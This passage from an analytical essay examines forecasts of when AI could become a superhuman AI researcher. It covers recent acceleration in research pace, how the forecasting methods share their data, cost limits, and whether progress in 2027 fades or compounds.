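The first three methods extrapolate the burst, with no mechanism that would make it fade or speed up further. The fourth extrapolates a strengthening link from capability to research speed. It gives December if the staff's reported gains are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago. Davidson's model assumes that acceleration sustains itself, so its date can't be evidence for that assumption.

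The six methods give similar dates partly because they share inputs. All of them depend on about a year of data, most of it from Anthropic. If AECI has overstated the recent pace, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

A slowdown alone would not delay the dates much. The research taste method puts the SAR eight to ten months after the forecast's publication. If progress had returned to its old pace the day after publication, the same advance would have taken 15 to 19 months, putting the SAR in the first half of 2028. This forecast therefore depends more on how close AI already is to the SAR than on whether the burst continues.

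That distance is hard to measure. Newsroom America relays the point that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, which is a large part of research taste. AI designed poor evaluations for METR's staff, and although designing evaluations is only one kind of research, this is a reason to doubt that AI's taste is already close to a good researcher's.

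### Why the earlier model missed it

Less than three months before the update, Kokotajlo had the most aggressive forecast in the group. He gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026, and a 50 per cent chance of a SAR before 2029. Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

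Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The first possible error they identify concerns the stage just before AI fully automates coding, where the model's assumed speed-ups were smaller than those in *AI 2027*.

The filtered version keeps the model but discards simulations that don't match METR's estimate. Because so few simulations had such a large speed-up, the ones that remain are unusual in other ways too. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. If that caused the acceleration, February 2027 is a reasonable forecast. If something outside the model caused it, such as a temporary gain from new training methods, the forecast relies on the wrong simulations. The date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May,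 because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those simulations than in most of the ones that match November alone.

All these dates assume that no company deliberately slows down. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. In December the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The postponement would be that short if most progress comes from research that continues during the delay, but it could be closer to six weeks if each generation of AI researchers has to wait for the previous training run to finish.

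### Fading or compounding in 2027

One reason to think the acceleration may fade is its timing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that dates from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist, writing after METR's report, looks at each company's ECI scores separately. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps, then, Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

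METR partly agrees, since it gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about why the pace is still fast, but its reasons are redacted. Speed-ups of similar size can have different causes, but the comparison shows that a laboratory can double its pace without much help from AI.

Under this reading, the forecast depends on what happens to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress continued at its new, faster pace after 2024, so Anthropic's might do the same. *METR Time Horizons* instead forecast a return to the slower pace by 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again.

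Other inputs may also run short. dprkay cites OpenAI figures showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile spent $7,500 a day on running AI in mid-August, double the amount five weeks earlier. Five more doublings at that rate would bring it to $240,000 a day by February 2027. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay guesses, few companies could pay it for long.

If the gains compound, better models keep raising the labour uplift, and each rise brings the next model sooner. Cotra considers further speed-up a reasonable default and says a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also relays an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

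But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if the product of the elasticities is between 0.4 and 0.5, well below the threshold of 1, progress speeds up only until it reaches 1.7 to 2 times the pace that staff and chips produce on their own. METR found about the same increase.

Even a steady pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing. In the example laboratory, where algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as usual, labour uplift has to rise about fivefold a year if r is 2, and 27-fold if r is 1. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold one in October. Taken at face value, these figures imply a six- or sevenfold rise per year, which is enough if r is 2 but far too little if r is 1. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different surveys.

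AECI scores in 2027 could help decide between these readings. In the table, the pace starts at 29 points a year in October 2026, and any later change is smooth.

| Pace over the following year | Points gained by April 2027 | Points gained by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half, to about the old rate | 12 | 21 |
| Stays the same | 15 | 29 |
| Doubles | 17 | 42 |

In April the fading and compounding paths would be only about five points apart. METR's estimate of the acceleration already ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its analysis choices, so a five-point gap would persuade few people. The benchmarks may also become less informative, since METR says those in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. By October the paths would be 21 points apart and much easier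 to distinguish, but most of the AI Futures Project's methods put the arrival of a SAR at around that time or earlier.
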